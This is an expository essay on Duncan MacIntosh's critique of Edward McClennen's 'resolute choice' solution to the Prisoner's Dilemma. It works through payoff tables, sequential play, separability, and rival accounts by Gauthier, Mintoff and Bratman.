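# Duncan MacIntosh on Edward McClennen's Resolute Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

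## The Prisoner's Dilemma and six proposed ways to cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that rational players can resolve to cooperate and then carry out the resolution, even though defecting would be better for them. Duncan MacIntosh replied in "McClennen's Early Cooperative Solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma" (*Southern Journal of Philosophy*, 1991). He summarized his reply in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), writing that resolutions "cannot rationalize non-maximizing choices". He thought the players should change their preferences instead.

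The word "early" in his title most likely marks the first of two statements McClennen gave of his view. It does not refer to cooperating early in a game. The first statement was a 1985 paper, "Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice". The second was in McClennen (1988), *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, where he called the 1985 paper "an earlier statement". In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) counted the 1985 proposal among some "early attempts" that readers should not confuse with his own, but found the 1988 one similar to his own in certain ways.

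The classification of six solutions below comes from the abstract of MacIntosh's 1991 reply. The sources for his detailed arguments are *Preference's Progress* and two other companion papers, *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) and *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991).

### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran an experiment with a game of this form in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. A suspect cooperates with the other by staying silent and defects by confessing.

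MacIntosh replaces the prison sentences with units of utility, which measure how well an outcome satisfies a player's preferences. The first number in each cell is yours and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting leaves you one unit better off whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. If being rational means maximizing, that is, choosing the option with the highest expected satisfaction of one's preferences, then a rational player defects. The other player defects by the same reasoning, and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

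Some apparent escapes from the Prisoner's Dilemma only replace it with a different game. Haji's (1989) doctoral dissertation, *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists the conditions for a genuine dilemma. Neither player's choice may depend on the other's. There can be no third option, such as bribing the prosecutor. The payoffs must also include everything the players care about. A prisoner who would gladly suffer for a friend is therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the prison sentences are.

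A promise does not help either. Two robbers might agree before the robbery that neither will confess if caught. But once they are in their cells, each still wants the shortest sentence, and confessing still gets it. MacIntosh also concludes that players who foresee this cannot even make the agreement sincerely.

Moral philosophers care about the game because many moral rules have the same structure. As MacIntosh defines such rules, each person does better if everyone complies than if everyone deviates, but each does better by deviating, whatever the others do. Showing that it is rational to cooperate in the dilemma would do much to show that it is rational to be moral.

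### One stage or two

In the standard, one-stage game, the players simply choose, given their beliefs and preferences. In a two-stage game, they first settle, in view of each other, the basis on which they will choose, and then cooperate or defect. (MacIntosh calls this a "two-step game" in *Preference's Progress*.) Depending on the theory, a player may settle on a resolution, a disposition or a new set of preferences at the first stage.

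MacIntosh lays out one such game move by move. You show what you intend to do, and then the other player shows what they intend to do. The other player acts, and you act last. It doesn't matter whether you know what the other player did, as long as each of you knows what the other intended.

This setting assumes that the players are transparent, meaning that each can see the other's basis for choice. Nobody thinks people are perfectly transparent, though we often predict one another well, and firms or governments that deliberate in public may come closer. The setting does not assume that either player can control what the other does. You can give the other player a reason to cooperate by being a certain sort of person, but your act of cooperating does not bring about theirs. If it did, cooperating would be the maximizing choice and there would be no puzzle. McClennen describes a game of that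 easier kind, in which the players announce their moves and may revise them in light of each other's announcements until neither makes a further change. A referee then carries out the final pair of moves. Neither player can defect alone under these rules, so even an ordinary maximizer cooperates.

Adding a first stage splits the dilemma into two problems. The first is whether it is rational to guarantee the other player cooperation. The second, known as the compliance problem, is whether it is rational to honour the guarantee once it has served its purpose and honouring it no longer benefits the player who gave it.

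### Symmetry, machines and side bets

Three of the six solutions are meant to secure cooperation without changing the players' preferences or principles of choice. The objections given here to symmetry and side bets are standard and are not quoted from MacIntosh's reply.

According to the symmetry argument, the players will choose alike because they are in identical situations and equally rational. The only possible results are then 3 each or 2 each, and a sensible player picks the first.

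If the payoffs count as amounts and not just as rankings, the argument doesn't need the players to be perfect copies. Let p be the probability that the other player does whatever you do. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and defecting has 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p is above three quarters.

The standard objection is that this calculation treats your choice as if it could affect the other player's. Your cooperating may be good evidence that your double will cooperate, but it doesn't cause your double to do so. If the other player cooperates with probability q whatever you do, cooperating is worth 1 + 2q and defecting is worth 2 + 2q, so defecting is better by one unit for every value of q. The players' likeness also doesn't settle whether to cooperate, because two players who follow the dominance argument choose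 alike too, by both defecting.

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which calculation is right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports committed defenders on both sides. MacIntosh sides with the causal theorists here, since he accepts the dominance argument whenever the two players' acts are causally independent. Anyone who accepts that argument has to look for a basis for cooperation other than the players' similarity.

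In the mechanism solution, each player delegates the choice to a machine that cooperates if the other player has also delegated and defects otherwise. Under MacIntosh's payoffs, if the other player delegates, you get 3 by delegating and 2 by not delegating, because the other player's machine defects against anyone who hasn't delegated. If the other player doesn't delegate, you get 2 either way. So delegating never leaves you worse off and sometimes leaves you one unit better off.

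Two machines that are each built to cooperate only if the other cooperates may wait for each other forever. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who wrote programs to play the game, had to work around this problem. The machines can avoid the loop if each responds to whether the other player has delegated the choice to a machine, rather than to the other machine's move.

MacIntosh's deeper objection is to dispositions that work like machines inside a person. Such a device is worth having only if its owner cannot switch it off, since an owner who could would do so and defect. But a device that cannot be switched off forces its owner to cooperate, so although installing it was rational, the cooperative act is still irrational by the owner's own standards at the time. In *Two Gauthiers?* MacIntosh extends this objection to hypnotic compulsions, strong habits and dead man's switches, and says that someone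 moved by such a thing against the balance of their preferences is its slave. Two players who each have such a machine still benefit, getting 3 apiece, but the machine makes them cooperate without giving them a reason to.

In the inducement solution, the players change their payoffs by making a side bet that pays off only if both cooperate. Suppose the bet adds an amount b to each player's payoff, so that joint cooperation is worth 3 + b to each. If b is more than 1, cooperating is the best reply to a player who cooperates.

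Cooperating is still the worse reply to a player who defects, since it yields 1 and defecting yields 2. The bet has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects (4 + b)/2 from cooperating, where b is the prize, and 3 from defecting, so the prize has to be more than 2 before cooperating is the better choice. MacIntosh makes a similar point about players who simply come to like joint cooperation best. If they act in secret, that liking alone gives neither of them sufficient reason to go first.

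The bets also need a third party to pay both players, because if the players bet only with each other, what one wins the other loses. The third party must be able to find out what the players did and be relied on to pay. If it merely promises to pay, the same compliance problem arises for the third party.

### Endogenous and exogenous solutions

Players may not have a machine or a bookmaker available. MacIntosh calls a solution endogenous if it is available to players just because they are rational, and contrasts it with solutions that require exogenous devices. Symmetry requires no device, but the players must be sufficiently alike.

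The oldest exogenous solution is political. On a common reading of Thomas Hobbes, people without a government are in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and they escape by setting up a sovereign who punishes those who break their agreements. With the payoffs above, a fine of more than 1 for defecting is enough to make cooperating dominate, because defecting then brings less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 1 against a defector. Haji doubts that Hobbes's people could set up a sovereign, because doing so seems to involve dilemmas of its own. Jean Hampton, another interpreter of Hobbes, disagreed.

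Once the sovereign is in place, people keep their agreements because it is rational to do so. But as Haji points out, keeping them no longer means giving anything up, so the sovereign removes the conflict between duty and interest without answering the person who asks why one should be just when injustice pays. MacIntosh also objects that Hobbes's citizens do the right thing from fear of a penalty. He wants people to do it because they have come to care about it.

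That is why the distinction matters to anyone hoping to derive morality from rationality. An exogenous device can make it rational to cooperate where there are police or enforceable bets, but it gives no reason to be honest where there are none. McClennen's complaint was that such devices use up resources. In a passage of his 1985 paper that Haji quotes, he grants that rational players do "well enough" with incentives and schemes for binding themselves in advance, but he thinks they would do better still by simply resolving to cooperate. This is an advantage only if rational players can keep such a resolution.

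### Resolutions, new principles and new preferences

The remaining three solutions are meant to work without devices. In the resolution solution, each player resolves to cooperate and then acts on the resolution. MacIntosh doubts whether resolving gives a player any reason to cooperate that the wish to defect does not outweigh.

Under the alternative principle solution, rationality does not require dominance reasoning. MacIntosh classifies McClennen's proposal as a mixture of this and the resolution solution, because McClennen says both that players should resolve to cooperate and that, under a sound theory of rationality, they should carry out that resolution.

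The best-known solution of this type is constrained maximization, which David Gauthier defended in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier asks which disposition would be best for a transparent player to have. A straightforward maximizer always defects, and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those who are similarly disposed and defects against everybody else, including, on MacIntosh's account, unconditional cooperators. The payoffs already given determine how well each disposition does.

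| Your disposition | Against a constrained maximizer | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The constrained maximizer does at least as well as the others in every column, and better than the straightforward maximizer in the first. It gains because others let it into cooperative arrangements that they would close to a known defector, even though cooperating itself still lowers its payoff by one unit each time.

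Gauthier also needs a step from the rationality of the disposition to the rationality of the act. The classical view holds that an action is rational if and only if it maximizes, whereas Gauthier, as MacIntosh states his view, holds that an action is rational if and only if it follows from an intention whose adoption maximizes. Repeated play shows how this differs from mere prudence. A straightforward maximizer may copy the other player's previous move to encourage cooperation, but on the last round of a series with a known end, there is nothing left to encourage. As McClennen notes, a constrained maximizer will still cooperate then with a partner expected to be another constrained maximizer, and a straightforward maximizer will not. MacIntosh objects that by the time of the act, the cooperative disposition is no longer the most advantageous to have.

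MacIntosh's own solution, preference revision, keeps the classical principle but changes what the players want. Before acting, each player acquires a preference for cooperating with people who have a similar preference. Acquiring it serves the player's original preferences because it gives the other player a reason to cooperate. Cooperating then serves the player's new preferences. The player therefore maximizes at both stages and needs no resolution or constraint to cooperate.

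## How McClennen's resolute choice leads to cooperation

McClennen first argues for resolute choice in the case of one person who makes several choices over time, then extends the argument to two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The 1985 and 1988 papers cover both cases. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is mainly about the single person, and he later wrote in *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998) that the book had only suggested the extension to other people. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) works through the two-person case in detail, but it came out two years after MacIntosh's reply.

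### Plans and three kinds of chooser

A plan specifies what someone will do at each choice point they might reach, given the plan's earlier choices and any chance events. McClennen's usual example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens. Ulysses wants to get home quickly and cheaply, but he predicts that he will want to follow the Sirens once he hears them sing. McClennen is interested in a Ulysses who can still deliberate when he hears the song and has learned nothing new, but whose preferences have changed. He sets aside the reading in which the song is an outside force that overwhelms Ulysses's will, as an addictive drug might.

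Before Ulysses reaches the Sirens, he judges that his best plan is to sail on and ignore their song. A myopic chooser adopts this plan without asking whether he will follow it, and drops it when he hears the song. A sophisticated chooser considers only the plans he predicts he will follow. Ignoring the song isn't one of them, so he pays for wax and rope and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it, which saves him the cost of the wax and rope.

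The first two types come from a 1956 article by the economist Robert Strotz. McClennen added the third in 1985. Johnsen and Donaldson independently noticed the same possibility that year but thought sophisticated choice easier to defend.

Dynamic consistency is the requirement that people do what they planned to do. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that, under McClennen's 1990 definition, it applies only if they have received no new information and made no involuntary error. Myopic choosers violate this requirement. Sophisticated choosers satisfy it by planning only what they predict they will choose, while resolute choosers do so by sticking to their plans when they later choose. New information about the outcomes can still be a good reason for a resolute chooser to reconsider a plan.

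### A dilemma played in sequence

Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, except that one moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Before they start, they discuss a plan in which the first mover cooperates and the second cooperates in return.

A myopic second mover accepts the plan sincerely. If the first mover believes them and cooperates, the second mover then sees that defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3, and defects, leaving the first mover with 1. Myopia seems to have benefited the second mover, but only because the first mover didn't foresee the defection. If the players are transparent, the first mover foresees it and defects, and each gets 2.

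Sophisticated players reason backwards from the last move. If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the first mover has defected, the second mover gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. So the second mover will defect either way. Knowing this, the first mover expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and so defects too, leaving each player with 2.

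The second mover could improve on this by paying a reliable third party to return the first mover's cooperation. If the fee is half a unit, the second mover ends up with 2.5. Any fee below one unit is worth paying, just as the wax and rope were worth buying for Ulysses. McClennen calls such results second best. He points out that, besides the fee, these arrangements take away some of a person's freedom and can be hard to undo if circumstances change.

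A resolute second mover adopts the plan of cooperating if the first mover cooperates and defecting otherwise. The first mover knows that the second mover will carry out this plan, and so cooperates to get 3 rather than defecting to get 2. The second mover could now get 4 by defecting, but gives up one unit by cooperating, and each player ends up with 3.

Only the second mover has to be resolute here. The first mover maximizes in the ordinary way, given what the second mover will do. McClennen makes a similar point about a longer game of his own, between players A and B. A can end the game at once, giving each player 3, or let B move. If B cooperates, A can either cooperate, giving each player 4, or defect, giving herself 5 and B 1. B would cooperate if A could be relied on to do the same at the last move. But B knows that a sophisticated A would defect, so A has to settle for 3 at the start.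 McClennen concludes that A's conflict is with herself.

### Why resoluteness serves the second mover's interest

McClennen compares what people get from different ways of choosing over the whole game. In the example, the sophisticated second mover gets 2, or a little under 3 by paying a small fee, and the resolute second mover gets 3. The payoff of 4 is irrelevant to this comparison because a transparent player who meant to take it would never have the chance. In a note to the 1988 paper, McClennen says this is a standard of individual rationality, not group rationality. Players who know each other to be rational "owe it to themselves" to cooperate, because doing so advances their own interests.

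The principle of separability stands in the way of cooperation. It requires an agent to make each choice within a plan as they would if the remaining choices were a new problem with no past. If the game began after the first mover had cooperated, the second mover would be choosing between payoffs of 4 and 3, and would take 4 by defecting. Separability therefore requires them to take 4 even when the choice comes at the end of a plan they have already adopted.

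The dilemma differs from the story of Ulysses in that Ulysses changes his mind about which outcome is better, whereas the second mover prefers 4 to 3 throughout. The second mover's ranking of plans conflicts with the ranking of the outcomes that remain. Before the game, the plan to return cooperation is better than the plan to defect because it leads to 3 rather than 2. After the first mover has cooperated, defecting leads to 4 rather than 3. McClennen therefore has to show that separability is mistaken even for someone whose ranking of outcomes never changes.

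He does this with a test for principles of rationality, which Haji quotes from a then-unpublished paper. On this view, rational choice is the choice of efficient means to one's ends. A principle is a requirement of rationality only if people who violate it choose means that are insufficient for their ends. Separability fails the test in the example because a second mover who violates it does better than one who obeys it.

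McClennen considers three defences of separability. One is that actions must come from the preferences people have when they act, since a past decision cannot directly cause a later action. He replies that someone may now prefer to do what they decided earlier. He thinks the benefits of the plan give the person a reason for this preference. The reply would be weak if the preference were just a taste for keeping to plans.

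Other defenders say that consistency requires people to choose the same way whenever the remaining options are the same. McClennen answers that this rests on intuition, and that after forty years of debate many people have the opposite one. The remaining defence is that people who violate separability might suffer losses. Myopic choosers do face such losses, because a clever trader can lead them through a series of exchanges that is certain to leave them worse off. But a resolute person avoids these losses by carrying out the plan they chose with the whole series in view.

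McClennen also applies the usual argument against myopia to sophisticated choosers. Decision theorists tell myopic people to become sophisticated because sophisticated people do better, and they assume that someone who understands this can change how they choose. McClennen thinks that sophisticated people can become resolute for the same reason. The parallel isn't exact, because the resolute second mover has to pass up a better outcome that is still within reach, which a sophisticated person never has to do.

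McClennen doesn't think that everybody should always be resolute. He regards sophisticated choice as advice for people who doubt their capacity to choose rationally and so have reason to take precautions. The book also addresses the objection, set out in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. Part of his answer is to treat a person at different times as a series of selves who have to cooperate. According to Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen holds that people can plausibly be resolute when both the earlier and the later self would lose if they were not. The second mover's later self gains in this sense because it gets 3 rather than the 2 that sophisticated players get, though it doesn't gain compared with defecting at that moment.

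### Choosing at the same time

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma neither player sees the other's move, so both have to be resolute. For this case, McClennen extends separability from a person's own past to other people's choices. Suppose you expect the other player to cooperate with a certain probability. The extended principle requires you to rank your options as you would if your payoffs depended on a natural event with the same probability, such as the weather. If you were sure of good weather, and in good weather defecting paid 4 and cooperating paid 3, you would defect. The principle therefore requires you to defect when you are sure the other player will cooperate.

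McClennen rejects this principle too, because players who follow it get less than those who don't. He accepts that this means giving up the dominance argument for defecting. This departs further from standard theory than the first mover had to in the sequential game, since the first mover could cooperate and still maximize. Rejecting the principle removes an argument for defecting but doesn't by itself give either player a reason to cooperate. The reason to cooperate is that each player gets 3 by choosing McClennen's way and 2 by choosing the standard way.

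The argument assumes what McClennen calls ideal conditions. The players are fully rational, and their rationality, the available strategies and each player's preferences over outcomes are all common knowledge, meaning that each player knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Since McClennen holds that rational players in such a game are resolute, a player who knows that the other is rational also knows that the other will cooperate. Each player's cooperation depends on this knowledge, so a player who doubts that the other is rational may have good reason to be cautious.

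Cooperation doesn't require that the players can find out afterwards who did what. McClennen illustrates this with Plato's story of Gyges, whose ring made him invisible and let him seize a kingdom. If everyone had such a ring, each person might gain by using it but lose more from others using theirs. McClennen argues that people who know each other to be rational would all leave their rings alone, because any reason one of them had to use a ring would be a reason for the others too. This argument assumes that everyone is equally hard to identify. He concedes that the case for cooperating is harder to make if only a few people can defect unseen.

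### Preferences that depend on context

The resolute second mover gives up a unit, but McClennen denies that they act against their preferences at the time. He distinguishes preferences among actions from preferences among outcomes considered apart from the plan that led to them. The second mover ranks the outcome worth 4 above the outcome worth 3, but as part of the plan, they rank cooperating above defecting. They act on this second ranking, so at the moment of choice they do what they most prefer.

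Preferences depend on context if someone can rank the same two actions differently depending on the plan the actions belong to, even when the outcomes still available are the same. The second mover would prefer the action that brings 4 to the one that brings 3 if the choice were a new problem, but prefers the one that brings 3 after agreeing to return the first mover's cooperation. Standard theory rules this out by assuming that preferences are context free. According to *Introduction and sketch of the main argument* (1990), the opening chapter of McClennen's book, this assumption is usually implicit.

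McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call a resolute agent a "constrained maximizer", Gauthier's term. The agent maximizes their preferences for the available actions without constraint and fails to maximize only their preferences over outcomes considered separately. Lotito's claim that a resolute agent makes a choice they disprefer fits the 1988 account only if it refers to outcomes.

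The 1988 paper also answers a worry, which McClennen takes from the economist Amartya Sen, that players who cooperate out of concern for each other are not in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma. In a passage that Haji quotes, McClennen replies that his players have exactly the same preferences for outcomes as players in the standard dilemma. He disputes only the assumption that these preferences must determine their preferences over actions. Haji is not satisfied and asks which set of preferences decides whether the players are in the dilemma.

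McClennen claims that in some situations a preference that varies with context is useful to the person who has it, and is rational for that reason. Often, though, such preferences are a sign of confusion. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, for example, showed that people change their choices when someone describes the same options in different words, and McClennen grants that these shifts are irrational.

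### From the 1985 paper to the 1988 paper

In a 1985 paper, McClennen already held that preferences depend on context. In passages that Haji quotes, McClennen defends cooperation as maximizing utility in each particular choice, where the utility depends on the situation. He also denies that a rational person chooses something other than what they prefer at the time, because what people choose is evidence of what they prefer.

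In 1988, McClennen seems mostly to make his earlier position more explicit. He identifies separability as the principle to reject and applies resolute choice to Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which had appeared in the meantime. He also states dynamic consistency in terms of preferences, so that a plan may require only choices that agree with the preferences the agent has when making them. This version makes clear that an agent who resolves to cooperate must also prefer to cooperate when the time comes. That may be one reason MacIntosh found the 1988 proposal closer to his own.

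These papers support MacIntosh's classification of McClennen's solution as a mixture of resolution and alternative principle. The alternative principle is a theory of rationality without separability. The players need both parts, because someone who made the resolution but kept separability would defect when the time came, like the myopic second mover. Without adopting a plan, a player who gave up separability would have no earlier decision to carry out.

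## MacIntosh's objection that a resolution cannot justify cooperating

MacIntosh had already raised this objection in *Two Gauthiers?*. If a prisoner still wants the shortest sentence, he asked, "why keep to McClennen's proposed resolutions?" He added that a player who resolves to cooperate can be exploited if the other player hasn't done the same. This second objection is weaker, because McClennen's second mover plans to cooperate only if the first mover does, and his players who choose at the same time know each other to be rational.

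MacIntosh thought Gauthier's constrained maximization had the same fault as McClennen's resolutions, and he argued against Gauthier at much greater length. The argument against McClennen below is a reconstruction based on what MacIntosh wrote against Gauthier in *Two Gauthiers?* and *Preference's Progress*, with a resolution in place of Gauthier's disposition.

### How a commitment lapses

Take the sequential game, in which the second mover resolves to return the first mover's cooperation.

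1. The second mover makes the resolution because having it pays. They expect 3 with it and 2 without it.
2. The resolution pays only by influencing the first mover, who sees it and cooperates. The players meet only once, so the second mover has no reputation to protect.
3. Once the first mover has cooperated, the resolution can have only one more effect, which is to make the second mover take 3 instead of 4.
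4. The second mover's preferences haven't changed. They made the resolution because having it paid, and by the same test they should now drop it and defect.
5. The first mover can work this out in advance and so defects. Each player gets 2, just as if the second mover had resolved nothing.

The second mover learns nothing new between steps 1 and 4, since both players knew from the start what effect the resolution would have at each stage. According to MacIntosh, it is this effect that changes. McClennen lets a resolute chooser reconsider a plan in light of new information, but MacIntosh's argument doesn't depend on that exception. The argument also applies to players who choose at the same time, as long as they have finished inspecting each other, because by then neither player's resolution can affect what the other does.

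MacIntosh considers several repairs to Gauthier's theory. A defender might say that an act is rational if it follows from a commitment about that choice that was advantageous to make. But two commitments meet this test, the one the second mover made before the first mover acted and the one to defect that they could make afterwards. MacIntosh thinks the later one should count because it fits the current circumstances. The defender might then require the commitment to be the best one overall. But the best commitment from then on is one the second mover will not revoke if we judge before the first mover acts, and to defect if we judge afterwards. Counting only commitments that someone had to make to gain an earlier advantage doesn't help, because committing to defect also brings an advantage, the extra unit.

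Gauthier answered in correspondence that people whose commitments lapse in this way don't deliberate in the most advantageous way, since others would know their commitments were empty. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, agrees, but he thinks that anyone who changes how they choose but keeps the same aims will face this difficulty, which he calls the reversion problem.

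### Revocable and irrevocable commitments

The second mover could prevent the lapse by making the resolution impossible to revoke, but they would then be like the owner of a built-in machine that cannot be switched off. MacIntosh describes such a person as having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally". His dilemma is that a rational player will drop a commitment they can revoke, while one they cannot revoke forces the act without justifying it.

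MacIntosh considers an objection to the second half. Nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible, so perhaps an irrevocable disposition is still the rational one to have. He replies that the difficulty lies in Gauthier's principle, which requires players to replace a disposition once having it no longer benefits them, even when they can't replace it.

Joe Mintoff, one of MacIntosh's critics, agrees with part of this. The philosopher Howard Sobel had suggested that people can sometimes make an act inevitable just by deciding on it, much as someone might handcuff herself to a stove so that she cannot answer the door. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, argues that such a decision would not be an intention. People who intend something are in favour of doing it, can reconsider it, and work out what else they need to do to carry it out. The handcuffed woman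 may not be in favour of staying away from the door at all, since she may be struggling to reach it.

Mintoff also describes an intention that someone forms normally but that then keeps them from considering reasons against it. He grants that this could still function as an intention, so not every irrevocable commitment is like MacIntosh's examples of hypnosis and dead man's switches. But if only desires and preferences are reasons for action, he doesn't think blocking out other reasons explains how the intention makes the act rational.

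McClennen's resolutions are revocable, so to refute him MacIntosh has to show that a rational second mover would drop a resolution they are free to keep.

### Changing one's principle of choice

McClennen thinks the second mover can keep the resolution because a sound theory of rationality doesn't include separability. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh argues against any solution in which players change their principle of choice but keep their preferences. He imagines a player who still wants the shortest sentence but adopts a new principle of doing what is jointly best with anyone who shares it and maximizing individually against everyone else. Two such players would cooperate. MacIntosh accepts that it may be rational to adopt this principle, but he says doing so is just becoming irrational, because the later acts will be irrational.

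MacIntosh argues that someone can justify an act by saying that, all things considered, they prefer to do it for its own sake, or that it will help them get something they prefer. A player who cooperates but would still most like to be the only defector can't say either. If the player appeals to their earlier decision to adopt the principle, MacIntosh asks why they didn't give it up once it no longer helped them get what they prefer. If they couldn't give it up, they are in the same position as someone with an irrevocable disposition.

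MacIntosh therefore thinks that maximizing describes what it is to have a conclusive reason, rather than being one rule among several that people might choose to follow. In his view, it is the only principle under which people can truthfully explain an act by saying that they wanted to do it or had to do it to get what they wanted.

He applies this to plans too. A plan might cause people to act, as training does. Basketball players develop reflexes that work without deliberation, and acting on them is still rational because they help the players win. But if a plan is meant as a reason that competes with a person's preferences, the person has two conflicting rankings and no way to tell which act is rational. MacIntosh concludes that a rational act must follow from a single consistent ranking. The second mover's plan differs from a basketball reflex because carrying it out after the first mover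 has cooperated leaves the second mover one unit worse off than defecting would.

### Whether the objection begs the question

McClennen can reply that step 4 assumes separability, because it judges the resolution by the consequences of having it from that point on, as if the rest of the game were a new problem. McClennen compares what each way of choosing yields over the whole game, and that comparison doesn't change once the first mover has cooperated.

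MacIntosh writes that people often accused him of begging the question against Gauthier by simply assuming that non-maximizing acts are irrational. He denies the charge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that it is rational to choose by a rule if having the rule maximizes, but he argues that having Gauthier's rule no longer maximizes when the time comes to use it. He gives the same answer to Christopher Morris, a referee who asked why people who aim to maximize must also use maximizing as their rule for each decision.

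The answer has some force against Gauthier, who wrote in *Morals by Agreement* that practical rationality is the maximal satisfaction of present preferences. If that is the standard, MacIntosh can fairly apply it again later. McClennen never agreed to test a resolution again at each stage. His 1985 argument was about maximizing in particular choices, and Haji quotes him contrasting it with Gauthier's, which McClennen takes to be about maximizing in the choice of dispositions. Showing that a disposition is no longer advantageous therefore doesn't refute McClennen.

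MacIntosh also argues from his view of reasons, but this argument doesn't establish separability either. His view implies that a rational act must follow from what a person prefers on balance when they act. McClennen accepts this and denies only that the second mover has to rank the acts in the same order as the remaining outcomes. MacIntosh can't easily rule out a second mover who ranks them differently, because he allows people to prefer an act for its own sake and counts the acts they perform as part of the outcome.

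So the objection succeeds against a second mover who would on balance rather defect and cooperates only because of an earlier resolution. McClennen would have to call that choice irrational too. MacIntosh would need a further argument against a second mover who prefers to cooperate as part of the plan. In a note to his 1992 paper, MacIntosh was unsure which kind of agent McClennen had in mind. He thought McClennen's agents might have different preferences in such situations or might "just resolve to act differently".

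### Intentions that resist reconsideration

Mintoff (2000) answers the dilemma directly in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, arguing from a theory of rational intention that people can constrain themselves both rationally and voluntarily. His 2002 paper describes a theory that would allow this, which he calls a commitment account. On such an account, intentions are distinct from desires and preferences, and can give people reasons to act independently of them.

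His example is an offer of thirty dollars, paid now, to mow someone's lawn for the next ten weeks. Once you have the money, mowing takes effort and gains you nothing. But Mintoff points out that people wouldn't usually call you irrational for mowing the lawn because you intended to. People normally keep their intentions, although they can reconsider them when they learn something relevant. This suggests a third option in MacIntosh's dilemma, that you are free to revoke the intention but have no good reason to. Mintoff acknowledges that a commitment account still has to explain how an intention can be a reason. Sobel found the idea mysterious and remarked that an orthodox critic might call it magic.

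A theory of resolute choice also has to specify when people should reconsider their commitments. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) compares two answers from the debate about nuclear deterrence. According to Gauthier, people should act on a rational commitment unless something relevant has changed, not counting whatever had to change to trigger the commitment. According to the philosopher Gregory Kavka, they should reconsider if the stakes are high and the commitment clearly can no longer serve its purpose. If a country threatens to retaliate and its enemy attacks anyway, Gauthier's rule requires the country to retaliate, while Kavka's allows it not to.

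Mintoff finds Gauthier's result implausible for deterrence, but he still holds that it can be rational to keep an agreement to cooperate. The cases differ because a deterrent threat has failed by the time the question of carrying it out arises, whereas the second mover's resolution has worked and the first mover has done what the second mover expected. Kavka's rule doesn't clearly apply to a commitment that has succeeded. MacIntosh needs a stronger rule, under which people should drop a commitment once keeping it can only make them worse off.

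Gauthier later adopted a rule that treats the two cases differently. According to MacIntosh, *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) holds that people should keep a commitment only if they expect to end up better off than if they had never made it. The second mover passes this test, getting 3 rather than 2, and the country that retaliates fails it. MacIntosh replies that the reversion problem returns, because once the first mover has cooperated, the second mover does better still by forming a new intention to defect. This reply again assumes that the second mover should reassess their intentions at that point.

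He also describes a case in which the new rule prevents a good bargain. Another player will make it 80 per cent likely that they cooperate first if you guarantee that you will cooperate second, whatever they do. With the payoffs used here, the commitment has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6, compared with 2 if you refuse and both players defect. But Gauthier's 1994 theory forbids the commitment, because one time in five you will have to cooperate with someone who has just defected, which leaves you with 1. MacIntosh thinks the sacrifice involved in keeping it differs only in degree from the sacrifice people make when they keep ordinary agreements, and he finds it mysterious how a rational person could knowingly make either. McClennen's case for resoluteness is weaker in this example too, because your later self would be better off if you had never been resolute.

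Michael Bratman, whose work on intentions Mintoff draws on, gives a more limited defence of sticking to plans. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* argues that it is rational for people's intentions to resist reconsideration because people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate. Bratman emphasizes cases in which people carry on out of habit, without deliberating. He also restricts his view to avoid what critics call rule-worship, which is following a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. Such habits are little help to McClennen's second mover, who has time to compare 3 with 4 and can see that defecting yields more.

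### Whether resolute players do better

McClennen's whole case rests on the claim that resolute players do better than maximizers, which Haji questions. In his example, two prisoners get 9 each if both stay silent and 1 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Suppose their choices are so closely linked that each has a 99 per cent chance of matching the other's. The expected payoff is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1.09, for confessing and 0.99 × 9, or 8.91, for staying silent, so maximizers would stay silent as well. If the choices are independent, confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does, so maximizers would confess, and Haji thinks resolute prisoners would plan to confess too.

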